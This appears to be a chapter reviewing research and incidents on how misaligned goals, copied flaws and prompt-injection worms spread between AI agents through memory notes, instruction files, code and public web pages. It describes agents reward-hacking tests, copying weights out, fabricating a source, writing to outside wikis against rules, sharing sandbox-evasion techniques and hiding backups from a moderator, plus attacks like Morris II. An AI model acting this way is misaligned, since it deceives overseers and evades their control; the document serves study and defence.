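Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, studied a goal that an agent cannot act on yet. One of their 20 scenarios closely resembles the disabled test in the web shop. A coding agent works on software that charges payment cards, and a single test guards against a live fault that once double-charged 1,402 cardholders. In the first session, the agent's system prompt inclines it to remove the test so that releases can go ahead. But its task is an unrelated bug fix and it can only read the code, so the most it can do is leave a note in memory. In the second session, an agent with a neutral system prompt and permission to change the release receives the note along with a different task.

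Most scenarios follow this pattern, with the first session lacking a tool, a permission or an occasion. A run counted as propagation only if both of these things happened:

- The first session wrote a note that carried the goal. A judge model decided this by comparing the note with notes from the same model without the misaligned prompt.
- The second session took the harmful action. The researchers defined this in advance as a particular tool call, so no model had to judge it.

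The researchers gave the first session one of two kinds of prompt. One stated the goal, the action and sometimes the need to carry it into later sessions. The other described only what the agent valued and how it saw the world, with no instruction to act or save anything. In the card scenario, the second kind of prompt could describe an agent that strongly dislikes holding up releases for a fault that another team has to fix.

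| | Goal stated | Only values described |
|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 58% | 18% |
| Lowest model | 21% (Claude Opus 5) | 4% (Mistral Medium) |
| Highest model | 85% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Harmful scenarios | 48% | 14% |
| Undesirable scenarios | 68% | 22% |

The figures are shares of runs, with eight runs per model in each scenario. The researchers also tested an eleventh model, Claude Fable 5, but left it out of the averages because its provider's safety filter blocked 15 of the 20 scenarios. When only values were described, the goal of removing the test still passed on in 30 of 80 runs and in every model except Opus 5.

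In the last two rows, the researchers called a scenario harmful if the action was plainly wrong in itself, such as an agent copying its own weights to an outside machine, and undesirable if the action was wrong only in context. These categories don't reflect severity. One undesirable scenario, in which an agent refuses a doctor's verified request for an unconscious patient's records, scores 8 out of 10 on their harm scale, higher than removing the test. Goals that can pass for a workplace policy are therefore passed on more often than goals that are easier to recognize as harmful.

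A separate test ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the note and the opportunity to act on it. In eight pairings of a model with a scenario, those sessions kept adding their own notes. In five of the eight, the last agent still acted on the original note about as often as it would have at the start. The other three involved the most harmful goals in the test. In one of them, a session added a warning that the earlier entry was a hostile attempt to persist, and the goal spread no further. Sessions could add to memory but not delete from it.

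Switching to a different model didn't reliably stop a goal from being passed on either. GPT-5.6 Sol copied its weights out in one of eight runs when it had written the note itself, but in five of eight when GPT-5 Mini had written it. Das and colleagues think the first session often limited the spread, since many models that seldom wrote such notes acted on them almost every time they found one. Successors attempted the action in 72% of runs that offered the opportunity, but also in 32% of those that didn't. Checks on memory reduced the spread of goals but didn't stop it.

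### Between agents and between sessions

In *Mind Viruses*, a message carries an idea from one agent to another that has its own memory, which preserves the idea until the second agent meets a third. In the experiments by Das and colleagues, a goal passes through a shared memory store between two sessions that a user would probably regard as the same agent. The researchers call the second session a successor agent, and it shares only the store and, in most runs, the weights with the first.

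Das and colleagues tested only one step. They didn't check whether the successor wrote the goal down for anyone else, so their 58% measures only adoption. A note that stays in the store can reach later sessions even if the successor doesn't write the goal down again. The two studies' rates also aren't comparable, since one counts strong written support for an idea and the other counts a harmful act.

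The goals also differed. Papadopoulos and colleagues planted ideas that urged agents to spread them, and agents could learn to reject anything that did so. In the two-session experiments, the first agent used memory to pursue some other goal, and its note might contain only an instruction about what to do when a release comes up. Warning agents about self-spreading ideas would probably not help them catch such a note, as Das and colleagues also argue.

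Exposure was also easier because the software put the note in the successor's context as part of the agent's own records, whereas an agent meeting a stranger knows that the message came from someone else. Earlier experiments found that models changed their answers more often when told that an argument was their own.

### Goals that nobody planted

Experiments that plant a goal are good evidence about the later steps, because the successor sees only the note and should respond the same way whether the wording came from a researcher's prompt or the model's own reasoning. However, a note written without a planted goal might be less effective. For each model and scenario, Das and colleagues ran an automated search that rewrote the first session's prompt until the goal passed on in at least half of the trial runs or the search ended unsuccessfully. Their rates therefore depend on how well the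 search worked and where it stopped, and they present their results as proof that goals can pass on this way, not as an estimate of how often they do.

The paper's best evidence on how often such goals arise is its control, which used a neutral prompt in the first session. No model in the control pursued the harmful goal in any scenario. If all ten models had eight control runs in each of the 20 scenarios, there were 1,600 runs without a case, which is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.2%. The control also tested only for each scenario's particular goal, so it would have missed anything else a model chose to write.

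Models sometimes write unrequested instructions to later instances. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed 27 compaction summaries from one training run in which a model had added instructions resembling a jailbreak, according to Popular AI's *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* describes one, written during a coding task, that declared the model free of any duty to companies or governments. The model then resumed the task with no visible change in behavior. Popular AI reports that at least one of the 27 did affect what happened next. OpenAI called such cases rare, said it hadn't used that run for the final model, and has since fixed a fault in how the summaries were produced.

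These cases make the first step of the spread plausible, but they don't show the whole process. When a model writes an instruction and then ignores it, the goal has in effect been seeded but not adopted. Das and colleagues mention two other cases from developers' and testers' reports. An early version of Claude left hidden notes for future instances of itself, and in a cyber test, misaligned goals survived compaction.

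An agent can also leave notes for its successor without any harmful goal. Инк, a Russian business outlet, reports that an OpenAI model working as a researcher's assistant learned from workplace messages that an update might shut it down. It considered setting up an outside job to restart itself, but dropped the idea, saved handover notes and told the researcher. Marcus Williams, the OpenAI researcher who disclosed the episode, didn't consider it misalignment. Agents are supposed to leave notes for whoever continues their work, so it is hard to infer an agent's goal from the fact that it wrote them.

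Neither study could address goals that come from training. Das and colleagues put the misaligned goal in the first session's prompt, so the successor could not have the goal until it read the note. If the goal had come from training, both sessions would have had it from the start, and the note might have added only a plan or a reminder.

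## Instruction files and code as channels between coding agents

In the experiments on saved memory, software put an earlier session's note into the next agent's context before that agent did anything. Coding agents load part of a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its change history, in much the same way. Everyone who works on the project copies the repository, so it has far more readers than one agent's memory file. An agent that changes a file there can influence agents that other people run, including those built on other companies' models.

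### What an agent reads when it opens a repository

Many projects include an instruction file for coding agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with build commands, coding conventions and rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, starts each session by loading the CLAUDE.md files from the working folder and every folder above it into the context, with the working folder's own last. If it finds none, it loads AGENTS.md files instead. It loads instruction files in subfolders later, when it opens something there.

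Other coding agents also load instruction files, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of eleven agents. OpenAI's Codex joins the AGENTS.md files from the project's top folder down to the working folder. In Google's Gemini CLI, loading depends on whether the user trusts the folder. The Hermes agent scans instruction files for signs of prompt injection and blocks the whole file if it finds any.

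Claude Code gives CLAUDE.md files to the model as a user message, after the system prompt. Anthropic calls them "context, not enforced configuration" and doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them. A team that needs a rule to hold can use settings or hooks, which the software enforces whatever the model decides. Still, a user message normally has more authority than tool output. If an agent adds a line to CLAUDE.md and the change goes into the project, later agents receive that model-written line in a user message.

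An agent may also write the whole instruction file. Claude Code has a command that studies the code and drafts a CLAUDE.md from the conventions it finds and from relevant parts of instruction files meant for other companies' agents. A bad practice in the code could then become a written rule, unless the user notices it in the draft.

Code, comments, commit messages (notes that accompany recorded changes) and issues (bug reports and requests) enter an agent's context as tool output when it opens a file, searches the history or looks up the problem it has to fix, so its exposure depends on what it chooses to read. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) reports that agents read 83.6% of the relevant code in the first turn of a project but only 35.4% in the fifth. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), four agents opened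 the project's policy on AI contributions in 12 of 347 runs. A harmful line in a file that loads automatically will therefore reach far more agents than the same line elsewhere.

### How often agents follow instruction files

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 621 instruction files with 6,541 commits (recorded changes) that agents made in 268 repositories. The study used a language model to pick out instructions that should leave visible traces in a commit, such as a naming convention, and to write scripts that checked for those traces. This excluded "Run the linter", because the changed files don't show whether the agent ran it. Average compliance was 66.0% for GitHub's Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Average compliance with instructions about testing was 49.2%. Agents followed some instructions consistently and others never.

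These figures are rough. When the researchers checked 94 of the scripts by hand, only 71.3% worked as intended. About a quarter of the instructions had a single relevant commit, so their compliance could only be 0% or 100%, which exaggerates the split between high and low rates. An agent may also comply with an instruction without being influenced by it, for example by copying a naming convention from the surrounding code. Voria and colleagues cite an experiment that comes closer to measuring influence, in which agents used tools named in an instruction file far more often than tools the file didn't mention.

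The wording of an instruction can also affect whether an agent follows it. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), Claude Code with Opus 5 complied with 78.0% of direct instructions and 64.2% of conditional ones. Adding a reason to a direct instruction made no clear difference (77.2%). Another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, complied less than 1.5% of the time regardless of wording. In the web shop example, agent A's advice to disable tests if they got in the way was conditional, so a direct instruction would probably have spread more easily.

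Agents seem more likely to follow a rule that adds a step than one that tells them to stop. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* tested projects that ask contributors to disclose AI use and projects that ban AI contributions. When the prompt quoted the disclosure rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed its role 77% of the time. When the prompt quoted a ban, three of the four agents never refused the work, and GPT-5.5 refused in only 10% of runs. The samples were small, and zero refusals in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 11.6%. Still, a protective line such as "never disable a test" may have less effect than a harmful line that adds something to the agent's work.

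### Comments that work as instructions

Instructions can also be placed in code comments. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) gave ten small open-weight models pieces of code to complete, each with a comment that called for something insecure. Depending on the model, 77.4% to 92.3% of the completions contained a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on ordinary tasks without such comments. The ordinary tasks used different code, so the comments may not account for the whole gap.

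The researchers also give a single example in which a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, refused a direct request for insecure code but wrote it when the same request appeared in a to-do comment. Their best automatic check missed about a third of the vulnerable outputs. Their models only completed code and couldn't look around a repository, so the test measures adoption after exposure. An agent with more context might notice that the comment was wrong.

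### Imitating the surrounding code

Existing code can also influence an agent even when it contains no instructions. Programmers normally want new code to match what is already there, so an agent that follows a project's conventions may also copy the project's mistakes.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, built 20 tasks from real memory-safety flaws in five C and C++ projects. They removed the code where each flaw had been, described what it should do without mentioning the flaw, and asked an agent to write the missing code. Similar code elsewhere in the repository came in two versions, one with the necessary safety check and one without. They tested the agent's code with an input known to trigger the original flaw.

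All five models wrote secure code less often when the similar code in the repository was insecure. The difference ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of secure code fell from 91% to 42%. Every repository had either secure or insecure examples, so these tasks can't show how much of the gap comes from bad examples doing harm and how much from good examples helping.

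Another experiment separated the two, using 96 web applications that agents wrote from scratch. Compared with having no neighboring applications, insecure neighbors lowered the share of results that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure neighbors raised it by 4.4. These effects were much smaller, probably because the new application didn't depend on its neighbors. Flaws in the neighbors made little difference if they were of a kind that couldn't occur in the new application. The agents were evidently copying particular patterns, since general carelessness would have spread across different kinds of flaws.

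In the C and C++ projects, telling agents to follow the repository's style widened the gap between secure and insecure surroundings to between 39 and 55 points. A warning about copying bugs, or a general reminder about security, narrowed it to between 11 and 32. In the web applications, the warning about copying bugs also reduced the benefit of good examples, so agents seem to have relied less on existing code, whether secure or insecure.

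The agents often had the knowledge to avoid these flaws. When the researchers asked three of the models to review vulnerable code they had just written, the models identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked in a separate copy of the conversation why they had written the code that way, they cited similar vulnerable code 76.5% of the time. Both questions came after the models had written the code, and asking about bugs prompts a model to look for them. Agents rarely mentioned the flaw unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in 11.8% of its final messages on vulnerable code, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

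By contrast, *SoK* (2025) reports an earlier test in which models shown 200 vulnerable functions reproduced vulnerabilities no more often than models shown the corrected versions. Sun and colleagues' experiment is the better guide to coding agents because its agents explored a repository and found code that closely matched their task, whereas the earlier test used single prompts.

Bad examples are common even without an attacker. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, describes a benchmark in which most of the agents' working solutions were insecure.

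### Copying another agent's shortcut

Sun and colleagues tested a single step, in which an agent reads flawed code and writes more of it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, followed a deliberate shortcut through more steps. They first trained small models on programming problems with a test program that submissions could fool. One model learned to add a configuration file that made failed tests appear as passes, and another learned to make the test program exit early and report success. The researchers then gave submissions from these two source models to other models as examples for new problems.

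A submission counted as a copied shortcut only if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter check. The table shows how often models copied shortcuts on the first attempt when they had ten examples to draw on.

| Model given the examples | Configuration-file trick | Early-exit trick |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
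| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The researchers suggest that the configuration file spread better because it looked like ordinary test infrastructure. Low rates on a first attempt could also be misleading. With three examples of this trick, GPT-5.5 copied it in 0.8% of first attempts. On problems it initially failed, it used the trick 14.5% of the time once it had seen the test failures and could try again.

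Hu and colleagues tested whether a shortcut could outlast its source by building chains of agents running the same model, with each agent using the previous agent's passing submissions as examples. Honest solutions usually diluted the shortcut on the full set of problems, but the shortcut persisted in several chains on hard problems, which the model solved honestly at most half the time.

A trick can spread more easily between agents when problems are hard. Suppose a small share x of passing submissions contains the trick, and each agent reads k of them at random. An agent sees the trick with probability of about kx, and if it then copies it with probability θ, about kθx of its attempts contain it. If the agent solves problems honestly at rate u, the trick's share of its passing submissions is about (kθ/u)x. With invented values of k = 5 and θ = 10%, the share shrinks by a factor of 0.63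 at each step when the agent solves 80% of problems honestly, and grows by a factor of 1.67 when it solves only 30%.

The early-exit trick grew along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents on hard problems, and the agents added comments that justified it more often and more persuasively. When GPT-5.5 could revise a failed attempt, it used the trick in 4.5% of cases if given three examples from the original source and in 29.5% if given three from the sixth agent in a Gemini chain. The justifications may have caused the increase, but the code also came from a different model and may have improved in other ways. The researchers supplied the examples directly, and an agent in a real repository might never read such examples.

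In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents three maintenance tasks in a row on real repositories. Each task ran in a fresh session, so only the code carried over. The agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own earlier changes than when they built on the human developers' changes. In one case, an agent reused faulty logic it had written for the previous task.

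Most of the performance loss came from failures that agents inherited and didn't repair. In 68% of later tasks, the inherited code already failed tests for earlier tasks, and only 1.9% of these tasks ended with all the tests passing. The agents never saw the tests, and in 28% of the failures the previous session had produced no valid change, so there was nothing to imitate. When the inherited code passed the earlier tests, agents did about as well as with human code. They could still have copied security flaws, which ordinary tests often miss.

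### Poisoned files and packages

Attackers have tried to reach coding agents through the same material. In July 2025, someone planted a prompt in an official release of Amazon's Q Developer extension for a code editor, instructing the agent to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon said the prompt had not affected any customer's resources. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used build tool. A script in the package looked for AI coding agents on the developer's machine and prompted them to search for credentials. In both attacks, people planted the prompts and ordinary software distribution delivered them, without one agent passing them to another.

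*Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* (2025) shows that coding assistants can write vulnerable code after reading a correct solution from the web with a few added characters that mean nothing to a person. The attack did not spread between agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) demonstrated such spread in a controlled test, where planted text moved between agents and was saved in files they load automatically.

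The clearest case of transfer between agents outside an experiment is still OpenAI's package store, where agents in a later evaluation found and reused code that earlier agents, not an outsider, had left.

### One change, from clone to the next agent

Suppose the web shop has a page that displays an order without checking whether it belongs to the person asking. Another agent, D, has to add an invoice page.

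1. **Clone:** D starts with a full copy of the repository, including the instruction files and the faulty page. No human reviews anything here, although some programs ask the user whether to trust the folder.
2. **Edit:** D reads the order page and builds the invoice page the same way. The new flaw exists only in D's copy, and a person watching the session could still stop it.
3. **Commit:** D records the change with a message saying it follows the existing pattern. The automated tests pass because none of them covers the missing check.
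4. **Merge:** D proposes the change as a pull request, a reviewer approves it, and it enters the shared version. This is the last point where human review can stop the flaw before other agents receive it.
5. **Next read:** Agent E clones the repository to add a page for refunds and finds two pages that agree with each other.

Removing the flaw after the merge is harder than deleting a bad line from the shared notes file, because D's page is a separate copy. Repairing the order page doesn't fix the invoice page, which E may still imitate. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) describes the same problem with duplicated logic in agents' pull requests. Reviewers reacted neutrally or positively to these requests while the duplication built up.

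Reviewers also have to keep up with the volume of code that agents write. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents daily at work, and a statement by Google that agents generate 75% of its new code. They add that people are reviewing a shrinking share of agents' code. Reviewers may be especially likely to approve a flaw copied from the same project, because it looks like the code around it.

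Teams could have agents do part of the reviewing. Hu and colleagues found that asking a coding agent to check its own work reduced copied shortcuts for every model they tested, though most models still produced some. Separate reviewing agents stopped most shortcuts, but most let more through when they could see that the submission had passed its tests. The reviewers that let almost none through also rejected some honest solutions.

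## Web pages written and read by copies of the same model

A repository reaches the people and agents who work on one project, while any instance with web access can read a public web page, no matter who runs that instance. No software loads the page into an agent's context in advance, so the agent has to find it through a search system or go to an address it already has. Another copy of the same model may have written the page.

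### How a guess becomes a fact with two sources

In an invented example, three agents running on the same model look up the same statistic on different days.

1. **Publish:** Agent F has to report what share of adults in a certain US state smoked in 1990. It finds no figure, estimates 24% from other years and posts the number on a public page without calling it an estimate.
2. **Rank:** Agent G searches for the same figure, and the search system puts F's page near the top because it answers the question directly.
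3. **Repeat:** G uses the 24% in a report, which its user puts online.
4. **Confirm:** Agent H searches, finds two pages that agree and states the figure with more confidence than F ever had.

Like agent C with the shared notes file, H counts one source twice. Suppose H starts out thinking the 24% figure is equally likely to be right or wrong, and an honest page is three times as likely to give that figure if the figure is right as if it is wrong. One such page raises the probability that the figure is right to 75%. Two independent pages would raise it to 90%, and three to 96%. A page copied from the first adds no evidence, so H should stay at 75% however many copies it finds.

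Shared weights make the error harder to catch. If H checks the figure by estimating it from other years, it may well repeat F's reasoning. H will also probably not recognize that a copy of itself wrote either page.

A single instance can complete a shorter version of this loop. In October 2025, OpenAI was testing how well a model could cite public data. When the model couldn't find what it needed, it uploaded a file to a temporary file-hosting service and then tried to cite that file in its answer, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Unlike F, whose estimate was careless, this model fabricated its source to pass a test. OpenAI published this case and five others in September 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It cautioned that the six reports describe individual instances and are not evidence of how often such incidents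 occur, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

### Whether search systems favor AI-written text

The second link depends on how a search system ranks pages. Older systems match the words in the query to the words on each page. Newer ones use a neural retriever, a model that converts the query and each page into embeddings and returns the pages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Many agents use these retrievers to search documents.

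In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that neural retrievers tended to rank AI-written passages above human-written ones with much the same meaning, an effect they called source bias. They built a test collection, Cocktail, by adding AI-written versions of the human-written documents to a standard set of search benchmarks. Because the two versions carry nearly the same information, if a retriever consistently ranks one kind higher, the cause must be something else, such as wording.

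*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) summarizes three explanations later proposed for why retrievers favor LLM-generated text. Retrievers have architectures similar to those of the language models that write the text. They also seem to favor text with low perplexity, meaning text that is easy to predict, and low perplexity may explain some of the favoritism among AI judges too. The third explanation is that the text a retriever trained on differs from the text it has to rank.

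None of these accounts explains how a retriever acquires the preference, but the paper proposes an explanation. Developers train retrievers on questions paired with passages that people have marked as relevant. If the marked passages also share surface features, such as smoothness, the retriever can learn to favor those features instead of relevance. AI-written text has more of these features, so it ranks higher.

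Later work has narrowed the original finding. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) compared retrievers before and after training on marked examples, using human-written and AI-written versions of two datasets, one of scientific claims and one of general questions. Before this training, the retrievers showed no uniform preference for AI text. Training on MS MARCO, a collection of search questions with marked passages, consistently shifted the rankings toward AI text, and training on AI-written text produced a pronounced preference for it. Xion and Nejdl conclude that source bias comes from training and isn't inherent in neural retrievers.

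This is only partly reassuring, because developers seldom deploy a retriever without such training. They can, however, reduce the bias by changing the training data. The result for AI-written training text also suggests a second, slower feedback loop around the first. As language models write more of the web, the next retriever will probably train on more of their text and may rank it even higher.

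Word-matching systems, by contrast, have shown varying preferences between human and AI text, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025). They remain common for large collections because they are fast. Public search engines also consider factors such as links and a site's reputation, which these comparisons leave out. A preference measured on matched pairs of passages therefore isn't enough to predict how high F's page would rank on the open web.

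### What a ranking preference does to an error

A simple example shows how such a preference could matter. Suppose people have written nine pages that answer a question correctly, and an agent has written one that answers it incorrectly. New agents then arrive one at a time. Each retrieves one page and publishes a new page repeating its answer. The search system is *w* times as likely to return any given agent-written page as any given human-written one, so *w* = 1 means no preference.

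The first newcomer retrieves the wrong page with probability w/(9 + w). Averaged over all possible runs, every later agent has the same chance of repeating the error. But in any single run, the first few agents strongly influence the outcome, because each page they publish makes its answer easier to find. The share of wrong pages settles at a level that differs from run to run, and that level is above one half with probability (1/2)^(9/w).

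| Preference for agent-written pages (w) | Average chance that a new page is wrong | Chance that wrong pages end up in the majority | Chance of retrieving a human-written page after 90 new pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 10% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 2 | 18% | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 31% | 21% | 2.4% |

Doubling the weight of agent-written pages nearly doubles the average error, but it makes a takeover by the wrong answer more than 20 times as likely. The last column shows how agent-written pages crowd out human text, mostly through volume. After 90 additions, the nine human pages are only 9% of the total, so they would be crowded out even if the search system had no preference.

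The model exaggerates the danger because its agents read only one page. If each new agent read three different pages and went with the majority, the single wrong page would always be outvoted, and every new page would be right. The loop is therefore most dangerous for obscure questions that only one or two pages answer, like those OpenAI's agents were trying to answer in the spring of 2026.

### The DseWiki episode, May to July 2026

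The fullest record so far of agents writing web pages for one another is *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which four independent researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, published on collusion.wiki on September 4, 2026. The agents left about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names they chose themselves. About 17,000 of the posts were on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for software developers that had received 20 edits in the previous decade.

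The researchers reconstructed the agents' task from the posts. Each agent had to look up a series of facts on the web, usually five, under time limits. It had fairly long for the first question (15 minutes and 44 seconds in one example), then a break (for example, 43 minutes) during which it didn't know the next question. After that it might have only 65 seconds per question. The breaks were perhaps meant to make agents collect useful data in advance. But many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an earlier agent's answer was more useful than any preparation. The agents were allowed to read the web but not write to it, and the researchers don't know whether the task was part of training or a test.

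On May 11, agents made trial edits on another public wiki, and on May 24 they began leaving lists of useful links on DseWiki. A moderator cleaned these up on June 2, according to the timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). Activity jumped on June 16, and agents made around 13,000 edits over the next seven days. They now addressed one another directly, asking for answers and pooling results. One agent compressed part of a large US dataset on colleges and stored it across several numbered pages.

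Agents also used the wiki to learn how the task worked. Some tried to predict upcoming questions by reconstructing the random seeds behind them (the starting values from which software generates its random choices). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes a set of "heartbeat" pages that let agents work out when their sessions were about to end. Agents shared ways around their sandbox restrictions too. One agent posted such a technique, and 14 minutes later another posted that it had used it successfully. The second agent's claim is the only evidence that the technique worked.

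By June 19 the moderator was deleting pages again, in alphabetical order. An agent noticed the order and saved a backup under a name beginning with ZZZ so that it would be deleted last. An agent also posted a notice that a clean-up was under way and told readers which page to try if the current one vanished. The agents evidently understood that someone was removing their pages, but the one that wrote the notice treated this as a storage problem rather than a sign that they were unwelcome.

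The editing stopped abruptly on June 22, and a last burst on a different topic followed on July 1 and 2. The attack on Hugging Face came later in July, and the researchers believe a different group of agents carried it out.

The researchers could see what the agents posted but not their chains of thought, so they could not tell how an agent weighed a posted answer or whether it checked the answer first. The wiki kept only edits longer than 64 characters, so some deleted pages cannot be recovered. The 3,700 names also cannot be treated as a count of instances, because nothing prevented an agent from using two names or two agents from choosing the same one.

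### Tracing the posts to OpenAI

When they published, the researchers had only circumstantial evidence of who ran the agents, but it was of several independent kinds.

- **Names:** Agents called themselves things like "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". Roughly half the names referred to OpenAI, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.
- **Where the edits came from:** 98.5% of the edits on DseWiki came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses.
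- **Who read them:** Within minutes of an edit, addresses that OpenAI lists for its web-fetching tool usually requested the same page. The researchers counted 380,901 requests from those addresses in June.
- **Visits by staff:** From June 21, 13 addresses registered to OpenAI visited the wiki with browsing patterns that looked human, as did 42 others that behaved similarly. The agents stopped posting the next day.

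The first two items are weak evidence by themselves, because an agent can call itself anything and Azure has many customers. The fetching tool is better evidence. Ordinary ChatGPT users also trigger it, but hardly anyone had reason to look at this wiki. Still, it shows only that OpenAI's models were reading the wiki, and an outside customer could have run those models on Azure. As evidence against an outside customer, the researchers cite the staff visits, the cost of running so many agents for six weeks, and the agents' attempts to attack the wiki and impersonate its administrator. They think OpenAI's filters for outside customers would probably have blocked those attempts.

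In a statement on September 5, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it hadn't disclosed this. It called the episode the "wiki incident" and said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, as a matter for research publications. OpenAI did not consider the activity a security incident and said it resembled behavior the company had already reported.

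The statement did not say when OpenAI learned of the posts, so the link between the staff visits on June 21 and the stop on June 22 remains an inference, though a strong one. Reuters reported that officials had known for weeks and that some employees met resistance, including from legal advisers, when they tried to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged it. The European Commission confirmed that the company had sent it an incident report about the wiki but wouldn't say when.

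### Traces on other sites

Within hours of the report, volunteers were searching other sites for identical strings of data, matching usernames and posts about the same obscure questions, Satter and Seetharaman write for Reuters in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Von Arx's group counted 23 previously unreported sites, and Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18. All the investigators Reuters interviewed agreed there were more than ten, though Reuters couldn't verify each claim.

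Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes most of the agent traces that one volunteer group found as a handful of posts, many of them unconfirmed and not yet traced to any company. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports two larger cases. On a chemistry wiki set up by a high school teacher, agents made close to 30 edits between May and July, leaving links that helped with one another's tasks. On simple text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa.

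Agents could also leave text in places not designed for writing. Vanderbilt University runs a link service with a public statistics page. Agents requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times, which left their queries about FBI crime data, along with someone's access key for that database, in a log that anyone could read.

*OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (October 5, 2026) describes edits that the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, found in a search of its own systems and attributes to OpenAI's agents. Almost all were tests on sandbox pages, which are set aside for practice, and none appeared where general readers would see them. A few edits to the settings of a citation tool looked like attempts to misuse it to fetch data from other sites. Some agents took notes about their tasks in a public note-taking tool, but the foundation found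 no sign that this led to coordination.

Similar agents writing in similar places produced a busy exchange on one site and isolated notes on another. Wikipedia's many active editors would spot an odd page, but that can't explain the lack of exchange in the note-taking tool. A note reaches another agent only if that agent looks in the same place. It is still unexplained how so many separate agents came to look at DseWiki.

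### Public pages as a shared memory

The agents on DseWiki used the web much as other agents use a saved memory file. A session that lasted an hour or so could leave an answer, a dataset or a warning that sessions starting days later could use. OpenAI could have emptied a memory store that it ran itself, as it did with the package store in July, but the wiki was on someone else's server. The site's operator spent hours cleaning up, and Helmut Leitner, who provides hosting for the wiki, told Reuters that OpenAI hadn't contacted him.

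Deleting pages worked badly because the agents made backups faster than one moderator could remove them, and some used several sites. The researchers were able to rebuild the pages from the wiki's edit history, which preserved much of what the moderator had deleted. The activity seems to have ended because the agents stopped running.

The episode is evidence for only part of the loop. Some agents published material that others retrieved and reused. The retrieving agents went directly to pages whose addresses they had, so search ranking played no visible part. It is also unclear from the posts whether an answer gained credibility because several agents had repeated it. Copying helped when the first answer was right, but a wrong answer would have spread just as easily among agents with 65 seconds to respond.

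The agents also had a strong reason to read one another's posts. An ordinary agent looking up a fact has no such reason, and would see a page like F's as only one result among many. The DseWiki figures are therefore weak evidence of how often agents take up one another's text by accident, and much better evidence of how readily they do so when the text helps with a shared task.

Their posts are still online. The researchers host a reconstructed copy, with personal information removed, for others to study, and Willison has turned the data into a searchable database. An instance that browses the web can now find the answers, the warnings about the moderator and the advice on getting around restrictions, and no moderator will delete them.

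## Adversarial inputs that copy themselves

The agents on DseWiki copied one another's answers because the answers helped them finish their tasks. An attacker can instead write an input that includes an instruction to copy it, so every agent that obeys also passes it on. Security researchers call such an input a worm, after the programs that have spread themselves between computers since the 1980s.

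The input must make the model that reads it do something its user doesn't want, such as leaking private data, and it must also get a copy of itself to a place where another agent can read it. Without the copying, the attack is ordinary prompt injection and stops at one agent. An input that only copies itself spreads like a chain letter without doing this harm. Many assistants read only what a retrieval system selects for them, so the copy must also be selected before it can affect them.

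### Morris II: email assistants (2024)

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built a worm they called Morris II, after the Morris worm of 1988. It targets email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up stored documents related to a request and adds them to the model's context. It spreads in four steps:

1. The attacker emails a user, whose assistant automatically stores the message.
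2. The user later asks for a draft of some other email. The retrieval system selects the planted message as relevant and adds it to the context.
3. The model writes the draft, appends private details from other emails in its context and repeats the planted text.
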